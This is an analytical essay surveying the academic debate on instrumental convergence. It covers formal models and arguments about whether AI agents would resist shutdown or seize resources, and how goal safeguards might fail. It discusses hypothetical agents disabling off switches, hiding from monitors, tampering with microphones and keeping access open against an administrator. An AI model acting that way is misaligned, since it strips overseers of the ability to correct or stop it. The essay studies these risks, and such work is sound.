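LeCun's first answer to Russell was that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that people can turn it off then. He is right about a single cup, because a robot that has finished its job has nothing left to protect. But his answer doesn't cover the time before delivery, and it is not very reassuring about a robot with 999 cups left to deliver.

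An agent may keep working on a goal even when the goal looks finite. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but an agent that maximises expected value continues as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. If the coffee robot is 99.9% sure that it has delivered the cup, staying on to make certain is worth at most 0.001 of a cup. Almost any downside to resisting shutdown would outweigh that, so LeCun's answer holds for finite tasks unless resisting has no downside.

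In the 2019 debate, Zador questioned whether killing the human would be the robot's best solution, since killing people is risky for any robot that is not omnipotent. People might retaliate, or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robot. He argued that an omnipotent robot could choose from endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared killing the human to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but an odd choice.

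Russell replied that he had only described the best policy in the problem as he defined it. He added that people are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. This second point is stronger. Zador shows that violence will rarely be the easiest way for a robot to stay switched on, which is a fair criticism of how Russell and Omohundro dramatise the argument. But the force field would protect the robot's goal as well as violence would, and it would leave people unable to correct the robot.

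The threat of retaliation deters a robot less when its task gives it more to gain from disabling the switch. Suppose the only risk in disabling it is that people may notice at once and destroy the robot before it delivers anything. The one-cup robot should then leave the switch alone unless the chance of this is below 5%. The robot with 1,000 cups to deliver should disable the switch even if the chance is as high as about 98%, since a 3% chance of delivering them all is worth 30 cups on average, compared with 19 for leaving the switch alone. If it discounts later cups at γ = 0.9, the limit falls to about 34%.

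LeCun claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, citing non-social animals such as orangutans, which he said don't dominate others. An instrumental goal can't be worth more than what it adds to the final goal. For the one-cup robot, staying on adds 0.05 of a cup, so a modest built-in aversion to touching the switch would easily outweigh it. For the robot with 1,000 cups, staying on accounts for 98% of what it could achieve. LeCun's claim therefore holds for only some tasks. Orangutans might not dominate others because they would gain little from it.

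A better version of his point is that instrumental self-preservation is easier to remove than an animal's drive to survive, provided that someone can arrange the right circumstances. A hardwired drive persists even when it no longer helps, as when a person with good reason to diet still craves sugar, whereas an instrumental reason goes away when the circumstances change, for instance when a second robot is ready to take over the task.

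As a last line of defence, LeCun proposed a second machine designed only to neutralise a rogue one. In the debate he claimed that it would win every time if both had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. He noted that a virus can kill a person despite having little or no intelligence. Russell called this solution terrifying. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who summarised both sides, understood Russell to mean that armed defensive robots might also have the wrong goals. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority over AI systems but not people.

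Defensive machines might make resistance too risky to be worthwhile, but an agent would still have its reason to resist. LeCun's guarantee also depends on the two machines having similar resources, so it could fail if an agent has gathered a large share of the available computing power.

LeCun also said the whole discussion was premature. He wrote that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, because engineers trained each one in advance and it then did its task without regard to the objective. Russell thought this a very weak argument. He was concerned with any machine that optimises a fixed, known objective, which he called the "standard model" of AI, and we can ask what happens as such machines improve even if we don't know how they will work. Part of LeCun's remark still holds, since a trained language model doesn't look up its training reward before it acts. But he also said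 nobody had a good design for a machine that could devise new strategies in the real world, and the agents that now do a day's software work unaided devise strategies all the time.

LeCun also maintained that a threat to humanity's existence has to be explicitly designed as one. Russell disagreed and offered climate change as a counterexample. He argued that nobody set up fossil fuel companies to endanger the world, but they pursued profit as a fixed objective, foresaw global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. People run these companies, and people have drives, so the example can't show that a machine without drives would behave the same way. It does show that pursuing a goal can cause great harm even when harm isn't part of the goal.

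LeCun mainly replied that designers would build safeguards into the goal. Bengio concluded that the dispute was about whether people could deal with misaligned goals, and he suspected that a 99.9% chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

Alex Turner, a researcher who was trying at the time to prove mathematically that instrumental convergence exists, later complained that the debate lacked a formal basis. He thought both sides should have fixed a task environment, stated their beliefs about which objectives an agent might have, and then argued about how likely seeking power was to be the best policy. For example, if people switch the coffee robot off only at night, when nobody wants coffee, and always switch it on again in the morning, it gains nothing by disabling the switch. Russell proved that there is an environment in which a harmless goal leads a robot to resist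 being switched off, and Zador described others in which it doesn't, but neither says how common each kind is.

### Why resources help, and when they don't

The argument for gathering resources works like the one for survival. Omohundro's chess robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. More of either would help it win more games. Its goal doesn't mention other people's property, so he infers that the robot will have reason to break into computers and rob banks. It will also have reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them.

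Bostrom argues that a very capable agent would not be satisfied with a modest amount of resources, because advanced technology makes them both more useful and easier to get. An agent that could build a self-reproducing space probe could settle a large part of the universe with one launch. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use material from elsewhere to plan better and build stronger defences. But he also says that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to acquire them, or for one that starts late and finds that competitors have taken everything within reach.

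Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into n regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action in each region, and the actions open to it depend on the resources it allocates there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent cares only about the final state of the universe, and its total score is the sum of its scores for the separate regions:

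U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if its score for that region is the same whatever happens there. People might live in such a region, so it matters whether the agent will leave it alone.

Their "Bit Universe" is a concrete example. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means burnt out. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and some regions count for more than others.

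Suppose an agent scores one point for each 1 in its own region of four bits, which starts as 0000. A second region, which doesn't affect the score, starts as 1011. The agent can burn bits to get the energy to change others. Using only its own region, it can burn two bits and turn the other two into 1s, which gives XX11 (X marks a burned bit) and a score of 2. If it instead burns all four bits of the second region, it can turn its own into 1111 and score 4. The best plan therefore destroys the second region, even though the agent is indifferent to it.

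Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the general result. Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and let u be the best score it can reach elsewhere without the region's resources. If it can take some of those resources, recover at least as much as it uses to take them, and then score above u, every optimal plan takes something from the region. If the agent does care about the region, but the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most Δu to it, every optimal plan still takes something as long as the agent could then score above u + Δu elsewhere. In the example, u is 2 and the agent can reach 4, so it will burn at least one of the other region's bits if Δu is less than 2.

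An agent that cares about the other region may still harm its inhabitants. If it also wants 1s there, it will change or burn nearly every 0. Inhabitants who liked the pattern 1011 would lose it whether the agent wanted 1s in their region or was indifferent to it. They would be safe only if the agent valued what they valued.

The model helps answer the claim that space holds so much energy that a powerful AI would ignore the Earth. An agent that can collect energy in the asteroid belt may also collect it here, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. They give a similar answer to writers who expect AI to trade with people. It will trade as long as it gains more by trading than by seizing resources, which is reasonable to expect if the machine isn't much more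 powerful than humanity as a whole.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" acknowledges that its theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. The results depend mostly on the assumptions. The model assumes that the agent finds the best plan without error, which would require near-omniscience. It also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, so it can represent the agent's death only crudely, for example by a rule that the agent loses all useful actions if some region enters a certain state. Extra resources never hurt the agent in this model, because they only add to what it can do.

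In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives an example in which gathering resources hinders an agent's goal. The agent wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It doesn't need to hoard resources or develop new technology, and it would be irrational to try, because that would delay the milk. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model doesn't cover this errand because the model scores only the final state, not how long the agent takes to reach it.

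Gallow uses such cases to separate the claim that resources would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Bostrom conflates the two. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. Predicting what an AI will do requires the second claim, which doesn't follow from the first.

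An agent sent to fetch milk has no reason to hoard resources, but it may have a reason to take some. Suppose the trip takes twenty minutes on foot, and an unlocked bicycle outside would take one minute to fetch and save eight. An agent that cares only about speed has a reason to take the bicycle and no reason to find its owner first. It has no reason to spend a month earning the price of a van. Each resource has to save more time than it takes to get, so a short errand gives the agent reason for a few small thefts at most, while a job that lasts for years could give it reason to get the van and much more.

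Some people expect a superintelligent agent to collect resources anyway because the costs to it would be so low. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling its costs low already assumes something about its desires. That is a fair warning about agents whose goals are unknown, but in the milk errand the goal is known and the only cost is delay. If a more capable agent could get a van in thirty seconds, it would have a reason to take the van too.

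## Whether most goals favour survival and power

In the coffee and milk examples, somebody has written the goal down. Nobody can yet do that for a future AI system, so people who expect such a system to seek power usually argue that it would do so almost whatever its goals turned out to be. Thorstad separates three claims in this argument:

1. Power would help with a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
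2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

Gallow's complaint about Bostrom was that usefulness doesn't establish pursuit. A warning of catastrophe also needs the claim about how far agents would go.

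Whether power is useful depends partly on what the word means. Gallow points out that if it means the ability to achieve one's ends with no drawbacks, more of it is useful by definition, but so are birthday candles with no drawbacks. If it means having options, more isn't always better. A longer menu takes longer to read, and having more options than others can cause resentment.

Gallow's billionaire example depended on the time and risk involved in getting rich. Thorstad's example removes the risk. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Nobody could predict what he will do from the usefulness of money without also knowing what else he values and how much.

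Whether an AI's goals would lead to catastrophe is a matter of degree. Most people, Thorstad included, hope to be paid every month, but far fewer would rob a bank. Very few want to rule the world, and most would find it unappealing even if they could do it. Similarly, an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument for catastrophe works only if an AI cares far too little about people losing control, or has other goals strong enough to outweigh that concern.

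People are a reassuring sample, though. The bank example doesn't show that machines will be as scrupulous as Thorstad.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, who had complained that the 2019 debate lacked a formal basis, tried to supply one with several colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019). They take a Markov decision process with known states and actions and ask what an optimal policy would look like if the reward function could be almost anything.

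They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it in a state s, they average over the reward functions that the agent might have:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of an optimal policy that starts in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average reward per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

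Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a hall, choose one of three rooms and stay there. Each of the four lasting outcomes has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent's power is the reward it can get on average from where it is. Once it is off, it has no choices left, so its power is 0.5. In the hall it can choose the best of three draws, so its power is 0.75.

An agent that cares mainly about the long run should choose the outcome with the highest of the four rewards. Shutdown has the highest reward a quarter of the time, so staying on is best 75% of the time. This holds even if the rewards aren't between 0 and 1, as long as they are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the rewards of two outcomes gives an assignment that is just as likely. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of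 them, and staying on is best in the other 18.

The theorem of Turner and colleagues generalises this count. Suppose that going right leaves an agent with a copy of every option it would have after going left, though with different states, and that the agent can reach these options only by going right or left now. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right better. Every relabelling that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left. If going right also offers extra options, even more relabellings can favour it.

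"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a more general result for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state if there are others they could stay in for ever. Since an agent can't leave the shutdown state, they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, where a ghost can end the game, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's own score. This tendency depends on how much the agent values future rewards. An agent with γ at 0 would compare only the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the hall, and would be as likely to prefer one as the other.

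Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and few trained systems are optimal at anything complicated. Designers also choose rewards deliberately, so some relabellings are more likely than others. In one of the environments they describe, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They only conjecture that patient agents will gather resources at other agents' expense, and they don't yet know when gaining power, as they define it, takes power away from others.

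*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It considers a range of decision procedures, including choosing at random and learning from experience. The result depends on whether the procedure is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings, such as the reward, can redirect it from one set of options to another. If there are more ways to redirect it towards staying on than towards shutting down, most settings will lead the agent to stay on.

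In 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the earlier result, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to its unrealistic picture of what rewards do. The theorem describes an agent that seeks reward, but a trained agent may come to pursue something else, as the one that collected keys did. He thinks his later paper with Tadepalli handles this better.

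### Thorstad's objections to the count

The 75% figure depends on counting shutdown as one outcome and the rooms as three. Thorstad exploits this by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, an imaginary large network of states in which the agent only does harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms, there are twelve outcomes, and the best one is in Dreamland 75% of the time. By the reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown, most agents should now enter Dreamland and stay there.

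This conclusion implies that we could make AI safe simply by telling it about Dreamland. A more natural answer is that an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, and would value them alike. But then we can no longer use the number of states to judge how likely the agent is to go there, and the same must be true of shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, and it seems right. We can count two outcomes separately only if we have some reason to think that the agent cares about the difference between them, and whether it cares depends on its goals.

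He also doubts that we can predict what an actual agent will do by relabelling its rewards. An agent that values being off at 3 and every room at 2 or less will shut down, even though most relabellings of its values would make it stay on. The theorem could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with different values, but Thorstad argues that the number of relabellings doesn't show this. He gives the example of an old lady whom he could either help across the street or rob. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her creates many more relabellings that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to have become a criminal.

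Thorstad thinks that even if the counting were sound, it would support the wrong claim. An agent that wants to save whales also benefits from being able to achieve its goals, so power in the sense of Turner and colleagues needn't threaten anyone. He thinks resistance to shutdown matters mainly as a reply to people who say we could switch off an AI that was trying to disempower us. In his view, it gives little reason to expect an AI to try. This slightly understates the importance of such resistance, because a robot that disables its off switch has already taken some control from people, though far less than it would take to permanently disempower humanity.

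Thorstad is right that a count of relabellings isn't a probability. But his example depends on a moral education that covered robbery thoroughly. An AI may face choices unlike anything in its training, and it is less obvious what would determine its values in those cases.

### What training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who work at DeepMind, address those unfamiliar choices in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They suppose that developers train an agent in one set of situations and then put it in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. A goal is compatible with training if the agent's behaviour in training was the best way to pursue it. They assume that the agent has learned one of the compatible goals.

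Many different goals can be compatible with an agent's behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, an agent learned to play levels in which the coin was always at the end. Its behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Their proof uses the fact that training rewards don't depend on states the agent never visited. We can swap the rewards of two such states and still have a compatible goal. The argument then goes like this:

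1. Suppose the agent never shut down in training, and that in the new situation it can reach n other unfamiliar states, each of which it can revisit again and again.
2. Take any compatible goal that favours shutdown. Shutdown must have a higher reward than each of those n states, because the agent collects it only once.
3. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the n states. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on, so the new goal favours staying on.
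4. There are n possible swaps, and they lead to n different goals. Every goal that favours shutdown is therefore matched by at least n that favour staying on.

Leaving ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on, which is 75% when there are three such states and 99% when there are 99.

A state counts towards n only if the agent is patient enough that its expected number of visits to the state, with later visits discounted by γ, is more than 1. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the state and then stays there, this number is γ⁹/(1 − γ). This is about 3.9 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.004 when γ is 0.5, so the state gives an impatient agent no such reason to stay on.

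The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative. If a designer added a small penalty for every step to discourage dawdling, shutting down would end the penalties and could be the best choice. Another assumption is that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose developers often switched it off during training.

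The most doubtful assumption, which Krakovna and Kramar list as a simplification, is that every compatible goal is equally likely. The agent in CoinRun is evidence against it. If training had picked the agent's goal at random from all the compatible ones, the agent would have valued unfamiliar places arbitrarily and might have headed for any corner of a new level. Instead it extended a simple rule that had worked before. Training favours some ways of generalising over others, which a count of compatible goals doesn't take into account.

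Thorstad expects generalisation to improve as systems meet a wider range of situations. He thinks an agent trained on a single game may well come to love keys, but a language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge can explain why that would be a mistake. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model could give the explanation and still act differently. A simple rule can also favour staying on, since an agent that has learned to finish whatever it starts may apply the rule when someone wants it to stop. The theorem establishes that good behaviour in training doesn't settle what an agent will do about shutdown in a new setting. How likely the agent is to resist depends on how training generalises, and we can learn more about that from experiments than from counting.

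### An agent with random desires

Gallow's approach makes fewer assumptions about the environment. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and treats them as a random draw. On average, we expect the agent to like every outcome equally. Its liking for an outcome is as likely to be a given amount above this average as the same amount below it, and we can't infer how much it likes one outcome from how much it likes another. Outcomes include the agent's own choices, so an agent that wants to calculate pi might simply prefer not to stop calculating to turn people into raw material.

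With desires like these, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, however different they are. So if its only options are staying on and shutting down, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. But when there are three or more options, some are more likely than others to be the best, and Gallow finds three biases.

The agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose it can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. The value of the toss is the average of two random desires. Such an average is less often extreme than a single desire, so the toss is less likely than either certain outcome to be the best or the worst option. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the agent chooses the toss about 30% of the time and each certain outcome about 35% of the time.

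An agent with random desires also leans towards keeping them, at least in many simple cases. Suppose the agent will later choose between two prizes, but will certainly take the first if it changes its desires now. There are three possible outcomes: either prize with its old desires, or the first prize with its new ones. If it keeps its desires, it can choose whichever of the first two outcomes it prefers. If the random desires for all three outcomes follow the same distribution, the best outcome is one of those two about 67% of the time.

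Finally, the agent leans towards choices that leave it more choices later. Suppose it sees a different prize every day for five days, and the game ends as soon as it takes one. The first day's prize is the best of the five 20% of the time, so the agent will wait the other 80% of the time.

Gallow finds no general bias towards surviving, gathering resources, developing technology or becoming more intelligent. An agent that improves its own mind may even leave more to chance, since it can't know what it will choose once it is more intelligent. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that having later choices is different from surviving. The agent can survive and end the game by taking a safe option, or it can pull the trigger, with a one in six chance of dying. If it pulls the trigger and survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with pulling the trigger,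 and its random desires don't make death any worse than life on average. The agent is therefore much more likely to pull the trigger than to take the safe option.

He adds that a bias can make something more likely without making it likely. If someone asks him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but he is very unlikely to choose either.

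A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that some of these results compare single plans, whereas many plans include survival. In the earlier example, one plan was to shut down and three involved staying on. All four were equally likely to be the best, so the best plan involved staying on 75% of the time. The bias towards later choices that Gallow describes works in the same way. His roulette game separates survival from choice only because the agent that plays safe survives with nothing left to decide. Outside such games, an agent usually has to survive to make later choices.

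This reply is persuasive about survival but weaker about getting rid of people. Gallow points out that other agents force decisions on us, so a future without humans might contain fewer choices. Gallow also notes that a plan to remove humans would leave much to chance, because they would respond. The reply also has the same problem as Dreamland, since it depends on how finely we divide up the plans.

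Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject even the idea that instrumental rationality favours keeping one's goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. They may be right about what rationality requires. But an agent that wants paperclips and plans ahead can still predict that letting someone edit its goals tomorrow will lead to fewer paperclips.

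### Power as a wider choice of gambles

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks that Gallow and Thorstad have exposed gaps in the argument, but that it contains some truth. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, in which each path ends in an outcome. Each strategy the agent could choose amounts to a gamble, meaning a probability for each outcome. The agent has more power when it has a wider range of gambles to choose from.

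He then considers an agent that maximises expected value and whose goals are random in a weaker sense than Gallow's. Swapping the values of two outcomes must not change how likely an assignment is, no assignment is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He compares a stronger and a weaker position under four meanings of "a wider range":

| What the stronger position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it over the weaker one |
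|---|---|
| Every gamble in the weaker position, and more | More than 50% |
| Every gamble in the weaker position, with room to improve on each in every direction | Practically certain |
| A relabelled copy of the weaker position's gambles, and more | At least 50% |
| A relabelled copy of the weaker position's gambles, with room to improve on each in every direction | More than 50% |

These results partly support the claim about survival. Death leaves an agent with a single gamble, which is whatever happens without it. If a surviving agent could get the same result by doing nothing, it has every option that death would leave it, and usually more. Free information also never narrows an agent's choices, because the agent can ignore it. Tarsney is more tentative about money, energy and computing power, because they widen an agent's choices in every direction only if they help with every possible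 goal. If the gain is large enough, the agent will also accept some loss or risk to reach the stronger position.

But the assumption that a surviving agent could do nothing and get exactly what it would have got by dying leaves out what the agent has to do to survive. If it has to fight off an administrator, then fighting and afterwards doing nothing leads to a different outcome from letting itself be switched off. Tarsney grants that most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind, so an agent will rarely find one position that offers every outcome available from another.

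He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have the power to veto one or the power to boost one. A veto rules out one outcome and leaves each of the other three with probability 1/3. A boost raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others with probability 1/6.

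- **An agent that is easy to please** values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. The veto is worth 1 to it, and the boost is worth 5/6.
- **An agent that is hard to please** values one outcome at 1 and three at 0. The veto is worth 1/3 to it, and the boost is worth 1/2.

We can't say which power a random agent is more likely to choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common. Knowing nothing about agents' goals therefore limits what we can predict from instrumental convergence.

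The predictions get stronger when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected value, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of gaining such power if it tries, and values success at 1 and failure at 0. Trying then has an expected value of 0.6, so the agent should try if it values a modest life without power at 0.3, but not if it values that life at 0.9.

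How much this matters depends on whether the AI has serious rivals. An AI without them might well have a chance at near-absolute power. In a world with many powerful agents, like the present one, even the strongest can't hope to get close to absolute power, and trying is risky. Tarsney's result is then little help in predicting what an AI will do. He also notes that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anything the others suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't defer.

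Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals, but he observes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That standard is sensible. However, his theorems can't show that the chance is that high, because they compare two positions for an agent whose goals nobody has influenced.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an action makes a goal more likely only in comparison with some alternative. Almost any agent does better by seeking extreme resources than by seeking none, but that is harmless if it can have a moderate amount instead. A reason to seek extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous, but most agents needn't have one, since a million dollars is no better than one dollar for buying a stick of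 gum. Sharadin allows that more resources would help with open-ended goals such as calculating pi, but argues that trying to get them is harder and can fail disastrously. This answers the claim that almost all goals favour seeking power, but it is less reassuring about a capable agent with an open-ended goal and an easy way to get more resources, and engineers may build many agents like that.

### Agents that want more than one thing

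Most of these models give an agent a single ranking of outcomes without specifying what went into it. In practice an AI system may care about several things, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this breaks the usual inference. Staying on may help with one of an agent's goals but be bad for its goals taken together, if the agent also wants to respect people's preferences. To predict what the agent will do, we have to know all of its goals and how it weighs them.

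Suppose the agent moving hospital records values a complete transfer at 10 and obeying the administrator at 3. If a successor would finish the job 80% of the time, staying on adds only 2, less than obedience is worth, so the agent lets the administrator close the account. If there is no successor, staying on adds up to 10, so the agent has reason to keep the account open even though it values obedience just as much as before.

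Additional goals can also strengthen an agent's reason to stay on. Suppose the same agent has two other jobs to finish that night, and staying on adds 2 for each of those as well. Staying on then adds 6 in total, so obedience, worth 3, no longer outweighs it, even with the successor standing by. Thorstad emphasises goals that conflict with survival, but an agent with many responsibilities may have many goals that survival helps it achieve.

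Additional goals weaken the case for catastrophe much more. Thorstad points out that a disaster for humanity would destroy many of the things an agent might care about. An agent that cared even modestly about the hospital's patients would have a strong reason not to harm them for the sake of their records. It might still have a reason to extend its own account by two nights without asking, if it thought that nobody would be harmed and that the transfer would otherwise fail.

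## Whether safeguards in the goal remove the incentive

LeCun's main answer to Russell was that no competent engineer would give a robot a goal that led it to disable its off switch so that it can deliver coffee. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that a person would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. He thought engineers could add missing safeguards later, and that this would be easier than governing people by laws because engineers can edit a machine's goal directly.

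In his HAL essay, which Human Progress also published, Boudry proposes that an AI's goals should have a time limit, and should hold only while the system is running and subject to further instructions. He suggests setting the AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown or reprogramming in any way. He also thinks an AI should not care whether authorised people switch it off.

### Deadlines, conditions and penalties

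A deadline weakens the incentive without removing it. The coffee robot with 1,000 cups to deliver could gain 981 cups by disabling its switch. If its goal covers only the first 20 cups, it can expect to deliver about 12 with the switch in place and 20 without it, so it would still gain about 8 cups by disabling the switch.

The condition that a goal holds only while the robot is running is ambiguous. If it means that only deliveries made while running count, it changes nothing, since a robot can't deliver coffee while it is off. Boudry presumably means that the goal should lapse when someone tells the robot to stop. But the designer still has to decide how to score a run that ends this way. If the robot gets credit only for the cups it has delivered so far, an order to stop keeps it from earning credit for the rest, so it has a reason to avoid hearing the order, perhaps by turning off its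 microphone. If it gets credit for all 1,000 cups, it has a reason to provoke the order, perhaps by spilling coffee on someone.

The robot has no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown if being stopped gives it exactly the score it would have expected from carrying on. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, credit the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a correction to the goal that keeps the two scores equal. This is close to the indifference that Boudry wants. But a robot that doesn't care whether its off switch works has no reason to keep it working. If the cable to the switch lay across the robot's shortest route, the robot would roll over it.

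Boudry's penalty works if people reliably notice resistance. Like the threat of retaliation, it deters the robot with 1,000 cups to deliver only if the chance of being caught is above about 98%. The penalty has no effect if the robot is certain that someone will switch it off before its first delivery, because it would score zero anyway and has nothing to lose by resisting.

A designer could instead rank obedience above any number of cups. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for goals of this kind, in which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. This ranking settles how large the penalty for resisting shutdown should be, but the designer still has to define resistance. An agent that manipulates its user into keeping it running is resisting shutdown, but one that is kept running because it does good work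 is not. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, uses this contrast to argue that a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown is complicated to train, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want.

### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

Russell doubted that designers know which safeguards to include. He said people build machines with the wrong goals all the time, such as social media software that selects posts to maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there are too many caveats to write them all into a goal, and that companies are under pressure to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

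Facebook found and corrected its mistake, as LeCun said designers would. But the correction was easy because the software had no way to preserve its old goal. LeCun's plan to add safeguards later depends on people being able to change the machine's goal, and an agent that can foresee the change may have a reason to prevent it.

Small experiments show how a goal can go wrong. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing, but an agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful and chopping as fast as possible worked well. It did the same in new places and destroyed the forest.

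A safeguard can fail in two ways. If developers penalise an agent whenever a monitor catches it resisting shutdown, the agent may learn to avoid the monitor. If they mostly shut it down at the end of a job, it may learn to accept shutdown only when the work is done, rather than whenever someone orders it.

Thorstad replies that these agents were very simple. He accepts that goals could go badly wrong if designers had to write them as short formulas, but he says language models can work out what people mean. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that such models understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. Russell had imagined a machine that, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours to test treatments on them. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, by then an old model, the same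 goal and asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused and explained that its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

This is a good answer to Mallah, because nobody has to list every caveat for a system that can supply most of them itself. But GPT-4o was only answering a question. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model carried out attacks that it often called harmful when asked about them separately. Giving everyone cancer is also an easy case. The agent moving hospital records could fully understand its instructions and still think the hospital would want it to keep its account open for two more nights.

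### The off-switch game

Russell himself proposes making the robot unsure of its goal. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the person knows which.

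- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

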